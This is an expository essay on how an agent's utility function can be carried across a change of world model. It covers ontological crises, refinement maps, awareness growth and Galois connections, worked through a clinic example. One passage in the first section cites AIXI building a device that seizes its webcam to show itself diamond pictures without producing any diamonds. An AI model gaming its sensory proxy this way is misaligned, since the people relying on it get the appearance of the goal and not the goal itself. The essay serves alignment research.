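# Judging whether values survive a change of world model: refinement orderings and distance metrics

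## Why a better world model can leave a goal undefined

An agent, which can be a person, a firm or a computer program, has a world model that describes the states it thinks the world can be in, how its actions change them, what it would observe in each, and how probable each is. A utility function assigns every state in the model a number for how good the agent considers it. To choose an action, the agent uses its world model to estimate the probability of each state that could follow, adds up the utilities of those states weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest total.

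A utility function therefore belongs to one particular model. It is a function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ from a set of states $O_0$ to the real numbers, and it has values only on that set. If the agent adopts a better model with a different set of states $O_1$, then $U(s)$ has no value for any $s$ in $O_1$. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. The agent cannot plan towards its goal until something supplies the missing values. The forum LessWrong gives the human example of a believer who loses faith in God, finds that goals built on the old view of life have become obsolete or even meaningless, and has to put together a new set of preferences.

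### An agent that must hold a temperature

De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can define the agent's utility in terms of that motion. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not sharply defined objects, and its new model need not mention them at all. The agent can now predict outcomes better, but it has no way to rank them.

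Temperature, however, survived the arrival of quantum theory. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee this kind of survival. It imagines two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but explain them by different hidden quantities. Alice's quantity is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever quantity Bob uses to explain the dependence between the observed parts, if and only if it meets two conditions: the parts are independent of one another given its value, and each part alone is enough to work that value out. Temperature meets both conditions for well-separated chunks of a gas at thermal equilibrium, because every chunk has the same temperature and nothing else links their microscopic states.

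This is of limited help to de Blanc's agent. The theorem assumes that the two models agree in their predictions about the chunks, but an agent often changes models because the old predictions were wrong. Even when the models agree, the theorem recovers only the concept, not the goal. In a region far from equilibrium, the chunks have different temperatures or none. If the programmer assigned utilities only to regions with one temperature, the agent still has no utility for this region.

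A designer could try to avoid this problem by making the agent's utility depend only on its sensory inputs. De Blanc considers this option, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, works this way. But the inputs are only a proxy for what the designer wanted. In an example from LessWrong's *ontology identification*, AIXI is asked for pictures of diamonds and can build a device that seizes its webcam and shows it such pictures, without producing any diamonds. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead defines utility in terms of the environment model that the agent learns, so that the agent has no reason to deceive itself. The designer must then write the utility function before that model exists, which requires assuming something about its contents, for instance that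 it will include certain kinds of objects.

Freezing the model is no better, because, as De Blanc remarks, an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives one reason for this. Errors compound, so an agent that plans with a model needs a more accurate one as its sequence of sub-goals gets longer. Capable agents will therefore replace their models, probably many times.

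Most replacements will be less drastic than the quantum one. In episode *18* of the podcast AXRP (2022), Stuart Armstrong puts them on a continuum from a car in an unfamiliar colour to a full change of ontology. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman also introduced newer terms for the problem. Model splintering occurs when one model's concepts break down in the move to another, and value splintering occurs when that breakdown makes the value function invalid. A Tartu thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that people have grouped many problems of unequal difficulty under one name, and identifies changes in granularity, the level of detail, as one broad category. These changes are the easiest to reason about, and a small example is enough to show the difficulty.

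### A clinic with three states, then five

An agent that chooses treatments in a clinic might have an old model with three patient states, each given a utility by the staff. Its new model splits two of those states.

| Old state | Utility | New states | Share of the old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| well | 10 | well without drugs; well on drugs | 0.5; 0.5 |
| under observation | 5 | under observation | 1 |
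| ill | 2 | mildly ill; severely ill | 0.75; 0.25 |

The three-state model is the coarse model and the five-state model is the fine model. The refinement map $q$ sends each fine state to the coarse state it is a case of, so $q$(severely ill) = ill. A block is the set of all fine states that $q$ sends to the same coarse state.

The staff never gave a number to "well on drugs". The agent could copy the old 10 to both fine states in the block, which means using $U(q(s))$ as the utility of $s$, but the coarse model doesn't require this. If the 10 was an average over all the patients whom the staff called well, the two utilities could be 10 and 10, 12 and 8, or 19 and 1. Doctors will want equal or unequal numbers depending on whether they regard lifelong medication as a burden, and the coarse utility function contains no information that could settle the disagreement.

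So the crisis can occur without exotic physics. It is less severe for the clinic's agent, which can trace each new state back to an old one, than for de Blanc's agent, which has no ready-made map between new states and old.

### Two ways to say that the values survived

When de Blanc's paper appeared, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought that looking for specific translation algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc himself called his method ad hoc. But judging a proposed translation is easier than inventing the right one.

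When an agent passes through a series of models, each with its own utility function, someone has to judge whether the last utility function is still the original goal. Constantin's essay *What's a good ontology?* (2015) mentions two standards for this, more or less in passing. Constantin reads de Blanc as asking that small changes of ontology yield "near-isomorphisms" between utility functions. She also holds that an agent which evaluates every change by its current values will accept only changes that leave future values "backwards-compatible" with earlier ones. The first standard concerns the distance between utility functions, while the second is closer to an ordering.

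A metric is a distance that is never negative, is zero only between identical things, and is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. Straight-line distance between towns is a metric, but walking time in the mountains is not, because walking uphill takes longer than walking back down.

Given one metric $d$ on models and another, $e$, on utility functions, the natural test is continuity. Write $U_M$ for the utility function that the agent holds under model $M$. The rule that carries the goal from model to model is continuous at $M$ if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that

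$$d(M, M') < \delta \quad \text{implies} \quad e(U_M, U_{M'}) < \varepsilon.$$

Once someone chooses how much change in values they are prepared to accept, continuity guarantees that any small enough change to the model stays within that tolerance. A radio's volume knob behaves this way. Letter postage is discontinuous if the price jumps by a pound at 100 grams, because no margin around 100 grams is small enough to keep the change in price within ten pence.

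Continuity is a weak requirement because the definition puts no lower limit on $\delta$, which may be far smaller than any model change that occurs in practice. If any two distinct models under consideration differ by at least some fixed gap, any $\delta$ below that gap satisfies the definition, and every rule counts as continuous. A useful test therefore has to state how much the values may change for a given change in the model. Small changes can also add up. Twenty model changes that each take 0.5 off the utility of "well" bring it from 10 to 0, yet each would pass a test that allows a change of 1 per step. Setting up the test is also difficult, because $e$ has to compare a list of three numbers with a list of five, which requires someone to match the states first.

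A partial order is a relation that is reflexive (everything stands in it to itself), transitive (if A stands in it to B and B to C, then A stands in it to C) and antisymmetric (two different things never stand in it to each other). It may leave some pairs unranked. For example, shopping baskets can be ordered by their contents, so that one basket is below another if everything in it is also in the other. Bread alone is below bread and milk. Bread alone and milk alone are incomparable because neither contains the other, and more measurement would not change that.

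World models behave much like baskets. Fong and Spivak's textbook *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018) orders the ways of dividing a set into parts: one division is finer than another if each of its parts lies inside a part of the other. Three objects have five such divisions. One keeps all three apart, one puts all three together, and the remaining three each join a single pair; no two of those last three are comparable. For world models the relation is "is refined by", and two models are incomparable when neither refines the other. A clinic that sorts its patients only by age and a clinic that sorts them only by diagnosis have incomparable models, however good both are. (Antisymmetry needs a small convention here: two models that differ only in the names of their states refine each other, so they have to count as one model.)

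The test that goes with this order is monotonicity along refinements. Each new model refines the last, and it may add value judgments but never reverse earlier ones. In the clinic, the coarse model ranks being well above being ill, so the fine model must keep that ranking. The coarse model doesn't rank being well on drugs against being well without them, so the fine model can rank those two either way.

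How strict this is depends on whether "settled" covers only averages or every case. Suppose the two well states are valued at 19 (without drugs) and 1 (on drugs), and the two ill states at 4 (mild) and −4 (severe). The averages are the same as before, $0.5 \times 19 + 0.5 \times 1 = 10$ and $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times (-4) = 2$, but the agent now prefers a mildly ill patient to a healthy one who takes medication. This breaks the staff's ruling if they meant it to hold in every case, but not if it was about averages. Galois connections, which are pairs of order-preserving maps between a detailed and a simplified description, can be used to state exactly which rulings carry over.

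Fong and Spivak distinguish functions that preserve the order of numbers from functions that preserve the distance between them. A function can do either without the other. The clinic's staff gave utilities of 10 to a well patient, 5 to one under observation and 2 to an ill one. Changing every sign preserves the distances but reverses the order, so the agent tries to make people ill. Cubing the utilities gives 1000, 125 and 8, which keeps the staff's ranking but changes the distances. This can change the agent's choice when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient well with probability 0.2 and ill otherwise. Under the original numbers its expected utility is 3.6, so the agent prefers to keep the patient under observation, which has utility 5. Under the cubed numbers the agent chooses the treatment, because its expected utility is 206.4 and that of observation is 125.

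### De Blanc's requirements already contain a distance

De Blanc translates a goal by building a map $\phi$ from the new states back to the old ones and giving each new state the utility of the old state it maps to. (The map may be uncertain, in which case the new state gets an average.) De Blanc asks three things of it:

1. The structure of the two models determines $\phi$, and the labels on the states make no difference.
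2. If the models are isomorphic, $\phi$ is an isomorphism.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ is nearly an isomorphism.

An isomorphism is a one-to-one matching of states under which actions have the same effects and observations the same probabilities. Two models either have one or they don't, so the second requirement needs no distance. As de Blanc admits, it also has little use, because an agent has no reason to swap a model for an isomorphic one. It leads up to the third requirement, which covers the cases that matter and depends on the word "nearly". The third requirement has no content until someone defines how far apart two models are and how far a map is from being an isomorphism. De Blanc supplies a measure later in the paper, as part of an algorithm tried out on an agent in a corridor, but the choice of measure is an extra assumption. The measure was questioned at once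 in the same LessWrong discussion because it is not symmetric.

The argument for the third requirement assumes still more. De Blanc reasons that both ontologies are models of the same reality, so one can expect each to be similar to that reality, and therefore to the other. That last step is the triangle inequality. With $R$ for reality,

$$d(O_0, O_1) \le d(O_0, R) + d(R, O_1),$$

so the left side is small whenever both terms on the right are. For this to make sense, reality has to be the sort of thing that can lie at a distance from a model. The argument also needs the old model to have been close to reality, which is doubtful for an agent in the middle of an ontological crisis. (Two models can lie close together when both are far from the truth, but then the inequality gives no reason to expect it.) Classical physics is close to the truth in what it predicts for a warm room and a long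 way off in what it holds the room to be made of. Whether it counts as "near" quantum physics depends on which of the two someone measures, and for an agent whose utility function refers to atoms the second is the one that hurts.

The clinic's split raises none of these questions. The three-state and five-state models are not isomorphic, and judging whether they are nearly isomorphic requires a measure, but the refinement map can be inspected without one. A distance metric suits other changes better. If the clinic corrects the share of mild cases from 0.75 to 0.74, no state splits. The two models are slightly inconsistent, and neither is a more detailed version of the other, so a requirement about refinements does not apply.

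Whoever approves a change of model must therefore decide which test to apply and what a pass proves. If the clinic's split passes the order test, the agent has not reversed any of the rulings that the test covers. The staff must still decide whether "well on drugs" should be worth 10 or 8.

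## Checking whether the new model refines the old one

Checking whether a new model refines the old one starts with proposing a refinement map $q$ that covers every coarse state. The map must then pass three tests.

1. Observation test: every state in a block gives each observation the same probability as the coarse state does.
2. Sum test: the probabilities of the states in a block add up to the probability of the coarse state.
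3. Transition test: under each action, all states in a block have the same probability of moving into any given block, and this is also the probability in the coarse model.

Write $P_0$ for probabilities in the coarse model and $P_1$ for those in the fine one. For all coarse states $c$ and $c'$, every action $a$ and every fine state $s$ in the block of $c$, the sum and transition tests require

$$\sum_{q(t)=c} P_1(t) = P_0(c), \qquad \sum_{q(t)=c'} P_1(t \mid s, a) = P_0(c' \mid c, a).$$

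(If the fine model also has more detailed observations, the checker first merges them into the coarse ones.)

Suppose the clinic's three-state model assigns probability 0.6 to "well", 0.2 to "under observation" and 0.2 to "ill". With the shares given earlier, the two "well" states have probability 0.3 each, "under observation" has 0.2, "mildly ill" has 0.15 and "severely ill" has 0.05. The blocks add up to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the map passes the sum test.

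A doctor can write this map down at once from the names of the states. A program that has only the numbers must search through 150 ways of mapping five states onto three. Two of them pass the sum test. One is the doctor's map, and the other sends "under observation" to "ill" and both ill states to "under observation", which works because the two old states are equally probable. The observation test rules out the second map if, for example, only ill patients run a fever. If nothing in the models distinguishes the two maps, an agent that picks the wrong one and copies the old utilities will value a severely ill patient at 5 and a patient under observation at 2.

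The transition test is harder to pass. Suppose the coarse model says a course of treatment cures an ill patient with probability 0.5, while the fine model says 0.6 for mild cases and 0.2 for severe ones. If 75% of patients are usually mild cases and 25% severe, the average is $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, so the coarse model is right about the first course. But mild cases are more likely to recover, so severe cases make up 40% of the patients who are still ill afterwards. A second course cures only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44$ of them, while the coarse model still predicts 0.5. The transition test detects this error because it compares the states in a block individually instead of averaging over them.

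### Changes that are not splits

Many changes of model do something other than split states. Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* connects an old model to a new one by a relation, a set of pairs that each match an old state with a new one. A refinement matches one old state with several new ones, and a coarsening matches several old states with one new state. An inclusion keeps all the old states and adds others. A restriction drops some old states, as when an agent learns that a possibility is false.

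Armstrong also grades relations by how they treat the probabilities, which he writes as $Q$. A state's partners are the states that a relation matches with it.

- A relation is Q-relational if every old state with positive probability has at least one partner with positive probability.
- It is Q-functional if every such state has exactly one such partner.
- It is Q-birelational if it is Q-relational in both directions, from old to new and from new to old.
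- It is Q-preserving if no set of states, in either model, has a higher probability than the set of all its partners.

The last condition implies the sum test. If a coarse state $c$ splits into a block $B$, the partners of $c$ are the states in $B$, and each of those states has $c$ as its only partner. The condition therefore gives both $P_0(c) \le P_1(B)$ and $P_1(B) \le P_0(c)$, so $P_0(c) = P_1(B)$. The table compares the four relations when every state has positive probability.

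| Relation, from old to new | Q-relational | Q-functional | Q-birelational | Q-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | yes | no | yes | if the sums agree |
| Coarsening | yes | yes | yes | if the sums agree |
| Inclusion | yes | yes | no | no |
| Restriction | no | no | no | no |

(Armstrong lists refinements as Q-functional too, but his definition excludes them, since a state that splits has several partners. The reverse relation, which is the map $q$, is Q-functional.)

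Restriction always fails the refinement check, even though ordinary learning from evidence takes this form. An agent whose blood test rules out severe illness has made no mistake, but its new model does not refine its old one. A failed check therefore shows only that the change was not a pure split.

The checker can often separate a mixed change into two steps. According to Armstrong, most model changes are refinements followed by improvements, where an improvement keeps the states and gives them better probabilities. Suppose the clinic splits "ill" and discovers at the same time that 0.25 of its patients are ill, not 0.2. The sum test fails on the combined change, but it passes if the checker first makes the split at the old total of 0.2 and then treats the rise to 0.25 as a separate correction. The checker then needs to measure the size of that correction, for example with the length that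 Armstrong defines for relations whose probabilities disagree.

Armstrong's conditions compare two probability distributions and do not involve actions. A relation can be Q-preserving and still fail the transition test, as the clinic's split did.

### Refining a refinement

An order has to be transitive, so a refinement of a refinement must itself be a refinement. Armstrong's conditions all survive composition, which matches an old state with a newest state whenever some state in the middle model is a partner of both. If every old state has a partner in the middle model, and every middle state has one in the newest model, then following the two links in turn gives every old state a partner in the newest. Replace "a partner" by "exactly one partner" and the same argument covers Q-functional relations, as long as every state has positive probability. Running it backwards as well covers Q-birelational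 ones. For Q-preserving relations $r$ and $p$ and any set $E$ of old states,

$$P_0(E) \le P_1(r(E)) \le P_2(p(r(E))),$$

and the same chain runs from new to old.

The transition test composes too. Let $q_1$ map the middle model to the oldest and $q_2$ map the newest to the middle. For a state $t$ in the newest model,

$$\sum_{q_1(q_2(u))=c'} P_2(u \mid t,a) = \sum_{q_1(s)=c'} P_1(s \mid q_2(t),a) = P_0(c' \mid q_1(q_2(t)),a).$$

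The first step groups the newest states into the middle model's blocks, and the second relies on the middle model having passed its own test. Observations carry over in the same way, since each state has the same observations as its image under $q_2$, and that image has the same observations as its own image under $q_1$.

An agent can check each new model against only the one before it, because after twenty exact refinements the last model still exactly refines the first. Small changes in utility, however, can add up to a large one over twenty updates.

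### Possibilities the old model lacked

Suppose some of the clinic's patients have stopped coming and nobody can trace them. They are not known to be well, ill or under observation, so the three-state model has no place for them. If the new state "lost" has probability 0.1, the others can add up to only 0.9, so at least one of them must fail the sum test. This change is an inclusion in Armstrong's terms and an expansion in the literature on growing awareness.

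*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) explains the difference between refinement and expansion with an example from Richard Bradley. Someone thinks that tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and also either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If it occurs to them that the day may or may not be humid, each possibility splits in two, which is a refinement. A probability of 0.2 for "cold and cloudy" stays at 0.2, and they only have to divide it between humid and dry. If it occurs to them instead that the day might be misty, and mist excludes the other four kinds of weather, they add two possibilities to the original eight, which is an expansion. The old probabilities must then shrink to leave some for the new possibilities.

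The best-known rule for how they should shrink comes from two economists. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that an agent who becomes aware of more should keep the ratios between its old probabilities:

$$\frac{P_1(E)}{P_1(F)} = \frac{P_0(E)}{P_0(F)}$$

for all events $E$ and $F$ that it already had in view. If rain with cold was four times as likely as snow with cold, it stays four times as likely after the thought of mist. In the clinic, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 become 0.54, 0.18 and 0.18. A refinement satisfies the rule automatically because it leaves the old probabilities alone. Karni and Vierø also have an axiom about values: the agent's ranking of lotteries must not depend on which acts it is considering. So becoming aware of new acts gives it no licence to change its mind about the old prizes.

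Some discoveries are harder to spot because the list of states stays the same. Karni and Vierø include the case of an agent who knows of a drug and a symptom, but learns only later that one can cause the other. A state that had zero probability then gets a positive one, and the sum test fails although no state has been added. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to cases in which discovering a new consequence rules out states that the agent used to think possible. Evidence also often arrives together with a new possibility. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) covers this combination and finds that an agent can obey the rule and still end up with different ratios, because it has also updated on the evidence in the usual way. The paper recovers plain reverse Bayesianism when that update rules nothing out.

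Mahtani found a more serious problem with reverse Bayesianism. In the example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of 0.5 to "the landlord is singing" and 0.5 to "Bob is singing". As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. You then realize there might be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" to stay equally probable, so you must give zero probability to another tenant being the singer.

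Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson had proposed a restricted rule, which exempts pairs of propositions when the new possibility bears on their ratio. It gives a sensible answer here, since the landlord and Bob stay level, at 0.4 each for instance, and the other tenant gets 0.2. In Mahtani's second case, you are about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The structure is the same, with heads in place of the landlord and the lion in place of Bob, so the restricted rule allows 0.4 for heads, 0.4 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. But you would then give a fair coin only a 40 per cent chance of landing heads. No rule that uses only the old probabilities and the logical relations can get both cases right, because the cases do not differ in those respects.

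Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, calls the objection "completely sound" and answers that the rule was missing an input: before applying it, the agent must decide which new proposition each old one corresponds to. In the flat example, the old "Bob or a tenant" corresponds to the new "Bob", and the other tenant is an addition. In the coin example, the old "tails" corresponds to "lion or Stonehenge", so the possibility has split. Each choice gives a consistent answer, and the contradiction appears only when someone uses both at once. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, likewise separates revising what the agent is aware of from extending its beliefs, and argues that a theory of the first has to come before any rule for the second.

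Mahtani argues instead that the new probabilities are settled by attitudes people had before they consciously thought of the new possibility. A first-time guest would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant and an old friend of the household would be astonished, so both must already have had some attitude to the possibility. Bradley doubts that such attitudes can justify the new probabilities. Someone who has never heard of a quetzal might be disposed to bet at even odds on any claim about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q", but that is no reason to believe to degree one half that quetzals can fly. Bradley's answer seems better for judging a change of model, since a checker can inspect a stated correspondence but not an unconscious attitude. He admits, though, that nobody has yet given a good account of why one correspondence is right and another wrong.

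### Splitting a catch-all

A catch-all in the old model can turn an expansion into a refinement. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give the agent a catch-all act that stands for everything it might do but has not thought of. When the agent discovers a new act, it splits the catch-all into the new act and a remainder. The same works for states. If the clinic's old model had contained a fourth state, "anything else", with probability 0.1, the new model could split it into "lost" with 0.08 and a smaller "anything else" with 0.02, and the sum test would pass.

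de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that all growth of awareness has this form. Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or poetry, and has never heard of short stories, still has room in their beliefs for "other". On hearing of short stories they learn to tell apart things that they used to lump together. The standard objection is that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to "other" without knowing what is in it. But a person can know a good deal about a catch-all, as de Canson replies. If the book comes from a lover of experimental literature, "other" is a good bet. Conversely, someone may know exactly what novels and poems are and have no idea which is more likely.

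This defence covers the sum test, which a catch-all will usually pass. A catch-all will usually fail the transition test, because the states inside it have nothing in common except that they are missing from the list. For example, an untraceable patient and one with an unheard-of complication are unlikely to have the same chance of being well next month.

It also needs a utility. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) gives the consequence "none of the above" its own utility, which is high for an agent that finds the unknown exciting and low for one that fears it. In the paper's example, a patient chooses between two drugs, each of which may succeed, fail or do something unforeseen. That makes nine states, of which the patient can fully describe four. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) objects that a single utility for everything unforeseen is too crude. People fear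 unknown side effects of vaccines, but an unexpected side effect found in clinical trials of sildenafil for another use made the drug a commercial success as Viagra. With one good and one bad unknown, a choice between two acts with two known consequences has sixteen states instead of nine. A checker could verify that something unlisted happened, but not whether it was the good unknown or the bad one, so it would have to take the agent's word for which block the new state belongs in.

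Suppose the clinic's staff had valued "anything else" at 3. This can't be the value of every case in the catch-all, which may include a permanent cure that everyone would rank above "well". If the 3 is an average and the staff now value a lost patient at 2, the remainder must be worth 7, because $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 7 = 3$. But nobody has any reason to value the still unimagined possibilities at 7. The staff should be free to revise the 3 instead, and London and Mohseni allow this by requiring only that the agent's present value match the value it expects to hold after splitting. A catch-all utility is thus a forecast of what the staff will think, and weak evidence that a later model has reversed their judgement.

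Anyone who adds the catch-all after the discovery to make the check pass has even less basis for its probability and utility, because they choose both already knowing what was discovered.

### Why the maps have to be kept

Even an exact pass can mislead. Every model refines a model with one state, "something is the case", and one observation, "something was observed". The map sends every state to the single coarse state, the probabilities add up to 1, and every action leads back into the same block with certainty. Passing this check is uninformative because the coarse model excludes no possibilities and its utility function ranks nothing above anything else. If a checker looks only at the latest step, an agent could merge all its states into one and then split that state into any model it liked, and the second step would pass. The first step is a coarsening, so the checker has to compare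 the final model with the one the agent had before the merge.

The other problem arises even when the coarse model is informative. A ball lies under the left cup or the right cup, with probability 0.5 each. One action swaps the cups' contents and another leaves them alone, and no observation distinguishes the two states. An agent gives "left" utility 1 and "right" utility 0. Its new model describes the ball by a coordinate that is either $-1$ or $+1$, but nobody recorded which way the axis points. (No state splits here, but a relabelled model still counts as a refinement because the order is reflexive.) Two maps are available:

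| New state | Utility if $-1$ means left | Utility if $-1$ means right |
|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 1 | 0 |
| $+1$ | 0 | 1 |

Both maps pass all three tests, but the agent tries to move the ball to $-1$ under one and away from $-1$ under the other. The order records only that the new model refines the old, which is true under either map. A distance between the models does not help, since they are isomorphic and any reasonable distance between them is zero. De Blanc's requirement that structure alone should determine the map adds a further problem. Structure gives no reason to prefer either map, so the only even-handed choice is to give each a weight of one half. Both new states then have utility 0.5, and the agent becomes indifferent to where the ball is.

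The same problem arose in a less symmetric model with the clinic's second map, which mixed up ill patients with those under observation. It also arose in Mahtani's cases, where two correspondences fit the same old and new possibilities.

Whoever checks a change of model should therefore record the map as well as the verdict. The maps can be recorded in a category, which consists of objects, arrows between them, a rule for composing arrows and an identity arrow for each object. Here the objects are world models and the arrows are the refinement maps that pass the tests. Composing two maps that pass gives another map that passes, and the identity map passes trivially. The partial order records only whether there is at least one arrow between two models. Even counting two models as one when they differ only in the names of their states loses the difference between the two ball maps.

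Keeping the arrows also makes it possible to detect a conflict that the order alone doesn't show. Suppose two teams separately refine the same old model and arrive at the same new one. Each team has a chain of valid maps, but the two composed maps may differ on some state, which then inherits a different utility under each. A checker who has both maps can find the conflict by comparing them state by state.

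Armstrong also arranges models and relations in a category, but notes that it does not yet accommodate improvements to the probabilities. For a pure split, the record is short. The clinic's map takes five lines, one for each fine state. The probabilities alone could supply every line except those for the two ill states and "under observation".

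## Carrying goals between coarse and fine models with Galois connections

A recorded refinement map lets us translate statements from one model to the other. In the clinic, "the patient is severely ill" becomes "the patient is ill" in the coarse model. Translating that back gives "the patient is mildly or severely ill", which is still true but less precise. Abstract interpretation is a theory of such translations. Computer scientists use it to work out which conclusions about a simplified description of a program also hold for the program itself.

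Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed the theory in Grenoble in the 1970s, to prove facts about programs without running them on every input. In one of their first methods, an analyser keeps only an interval for each variable. Campion, Mastroeni and Urban (2025), in *Relating Distances and Abstractions*, give the example of the set {0, 1, 4}, which becomes the interval from 0 to 4. If a variable $x$ can take only those three values, the analyser can rule out 7 but not 3. If the program divides by $x - 3$, the analyser will warn of a division by zero that never happens. Simplifying causes such false alarms, but the analysis is sound, because the interval never leaves out a value that the variable can take. A program that passes is therefore free of the error. Cousot (2024), in *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation*, recalls that engineers used ASTRÉE, an analyser based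 on the theory, to prove the Airbus A380's control code free of run-time errors before its first flight.

### The abstraction map and the concretisation map

Let $C$ be an ordered set of detailed descriptions and $A$ an ordered set of simplified ones, with more precise descriptions lower in the order. A Galois connection consists of an abstraction map $\alpha: C \to A$ and a concretisation map $\gamma: A \to C$ such that, for every $c$ in $C$ and $a$ in $A$,

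$$\alpha(c) \le a \quad \text{exactly when} \quad c \le \gamma(a).$$

In the clinic, a detailed description is a set of fine states that the patient might be in, and a simplified description is a set of coarse states. Inclusion orders both, because a smaller set is a more precise statement. For a set $S$ of fine states and a set $T$ of coarse states, the refinement map $q$ gives

$$\alpha(S) = \{q(s) : s \in S\}, \qquad \gamma(T) = \{s : q(s) \in T\}.$$

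$\alpha$ replaces each fine state with its coarse state, and $\gamma$ replaces each coarse state with all the fine states in its block. The two maps form a Galois connection because $\alpha(S) \subseteq T$ and $S \subseteq \gamma(T)$ both mean that $q$ sends every member of $S$ into $T$.

| $S$ | $\alpha(S)$ | $\gamma(\alpha(S))$ |
|---|---|---|
| severely ill | ill | mildly ill; severely ill |
| well on drugs; under observation | well; under observation | well without drugs; well on drugs; under observation |
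| mildly ill; severely ill | ill | mildly ill; severely ill |

Each map determines the other, so a designer who chooses how to simplify has also fixed how to translate back. Someone who knows only $\gamma$ can find $\alpha(\{\text{severely ill}\})$ by listing the sets $T$ of coarse states for which $\gamma(T)$ contains "severely ill" and taking the smallest. The four sets that include "ill" qualify, and the smallest is {ill}. This works for any $S$ because $S \subseteq \gamma(T)$ exactly when $\alpha(S) \subseteq T$, and the smallest $T$ that contains $\alpha(S)$ is $\alpha(S)$ itself. Similarly, $\gamma(T)$ is the largest $S$ with $\alpha(S) \subseteq T$.

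Galois connections also compose. Suppose $\alpha_2$ and $\gamma_2$ connect the newest model to a middle one, and $\alpha_1$ and $\gamma_1$ connect the middle model to the oldest. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\alpha_1(\alpha_2(c)) \le a \iff \alpha_2(c) \le \gamma_1(a) \iff c \le \gamma_2(\gamma_1(a)).$$

An agent that has refined its model twenty times can therefore translate between the first model and the last with a single pair of maps.

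### What the coarse model can express

The last column of the table shows the effect of simplifying a description and then translating it back. This combined map, $\gamma \circ \alpha$, is a closure operator, which means that it has three properties. Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2021), in *History of Abstract Interpretation*, explain each of them in terms of approximation:

- It is monotone, so a more precise input never gives a less precise output.
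- It is extensive, so the output is never more precise than the input.
- It is idempotent, so all the loss happens the first time and a second application changes nothing.

All three follow from the definition. Since $\alpha(c) \le \alpha(c)$, the definition gives $c \le \gamma(\alpha(c))$, which is extensivity. Since $\gamma(a) \le \gamma(a)$, it also gives $\alpha(\gamma(a)) \le a$. If $c \le c'$, then $c \le \gamma(\alpha(c'))$, so $\alpha(c) \le \alpha(c')$. The same argument shows that $\gamma$ preserves order, so the combined map does too. Applying $\alpha$ to $c \le \gamma(\alpha(c))$ gives $\alpha(c) \le \alpha(\gamma(\alpha(c)))$, and setting $a = \alpha(c)$ in the second inequality gives the reverse. The two sides are therefore equal, and applying $\gamma$ to both gives idempotence.

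If the closure operator leaves a set unchanged, the coarse model can describe that set exactly. In *Program analysis*, Bruni and Gori (2024) call such sets expressible. Eight of the 32 subsets of the clinic's five fine states are expressible, one for each set of coarse states. These include "ill" but not "severely ill".

The expressible sets determine the closure operator, which sends each set to the smallest expressible set that contains it. *Systematic Design of Program Analysis Frameworks* (Cousot and Cousot, 1979) showed that Galois connections, closure operators and families of expressible sets are equivalent ways of describing a simplification. Such a family need only include the set of all states and the overlap of any of its members. One simplification is at least as precise as another if it can express everything the other can. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977)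 had already shown that simplifications ordered this way form a lattice, which means that any two have a lowest member above both and a highest member below both.

This lattice of abstractions includes more than the models a refinement map can produce. Three objects can be divided into parts in five ways, as Fong and Spivak's example showed, but the subsets of three objects have 61 closure operators. Some of the extra ones can express a property but not its opposite. A clinic might have a term for patients who need a bed and none for those who don't. Its staff could then express "needs a bed" exactly, but their closest term for "doesn't need a bed" would be "any patient". A refinement map avoids this problem because the states outside a set of blocks always form a set of blocks too. This is useful for goals, since a coarse model that can mark states as good can also mark the rest as bad.

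### Settled and unsettled states

The simplest goal is a set $G$ of good states, with every other state bad. Suppose the clinic wants its patients to be able to live at home, which they can do if they are mildly ill or in either of the two "well" states. Only the fine model can express this goal. Each coarse state falls into one of three classes.

| Coarse state | States in its block that are in $G$ | Status |
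|---|---|---|
| well | all | surely good |
| under observation | none | surely bad |
| ill | mildly ill only | unsettled |

The coarse states that are not surely bad form the set $\alpha(G)$, which is {well, ill}. The surely good states form the set {well}, which is the largest set $T$ of coarse states for which $\gamma(T)$ lies inside $G$.

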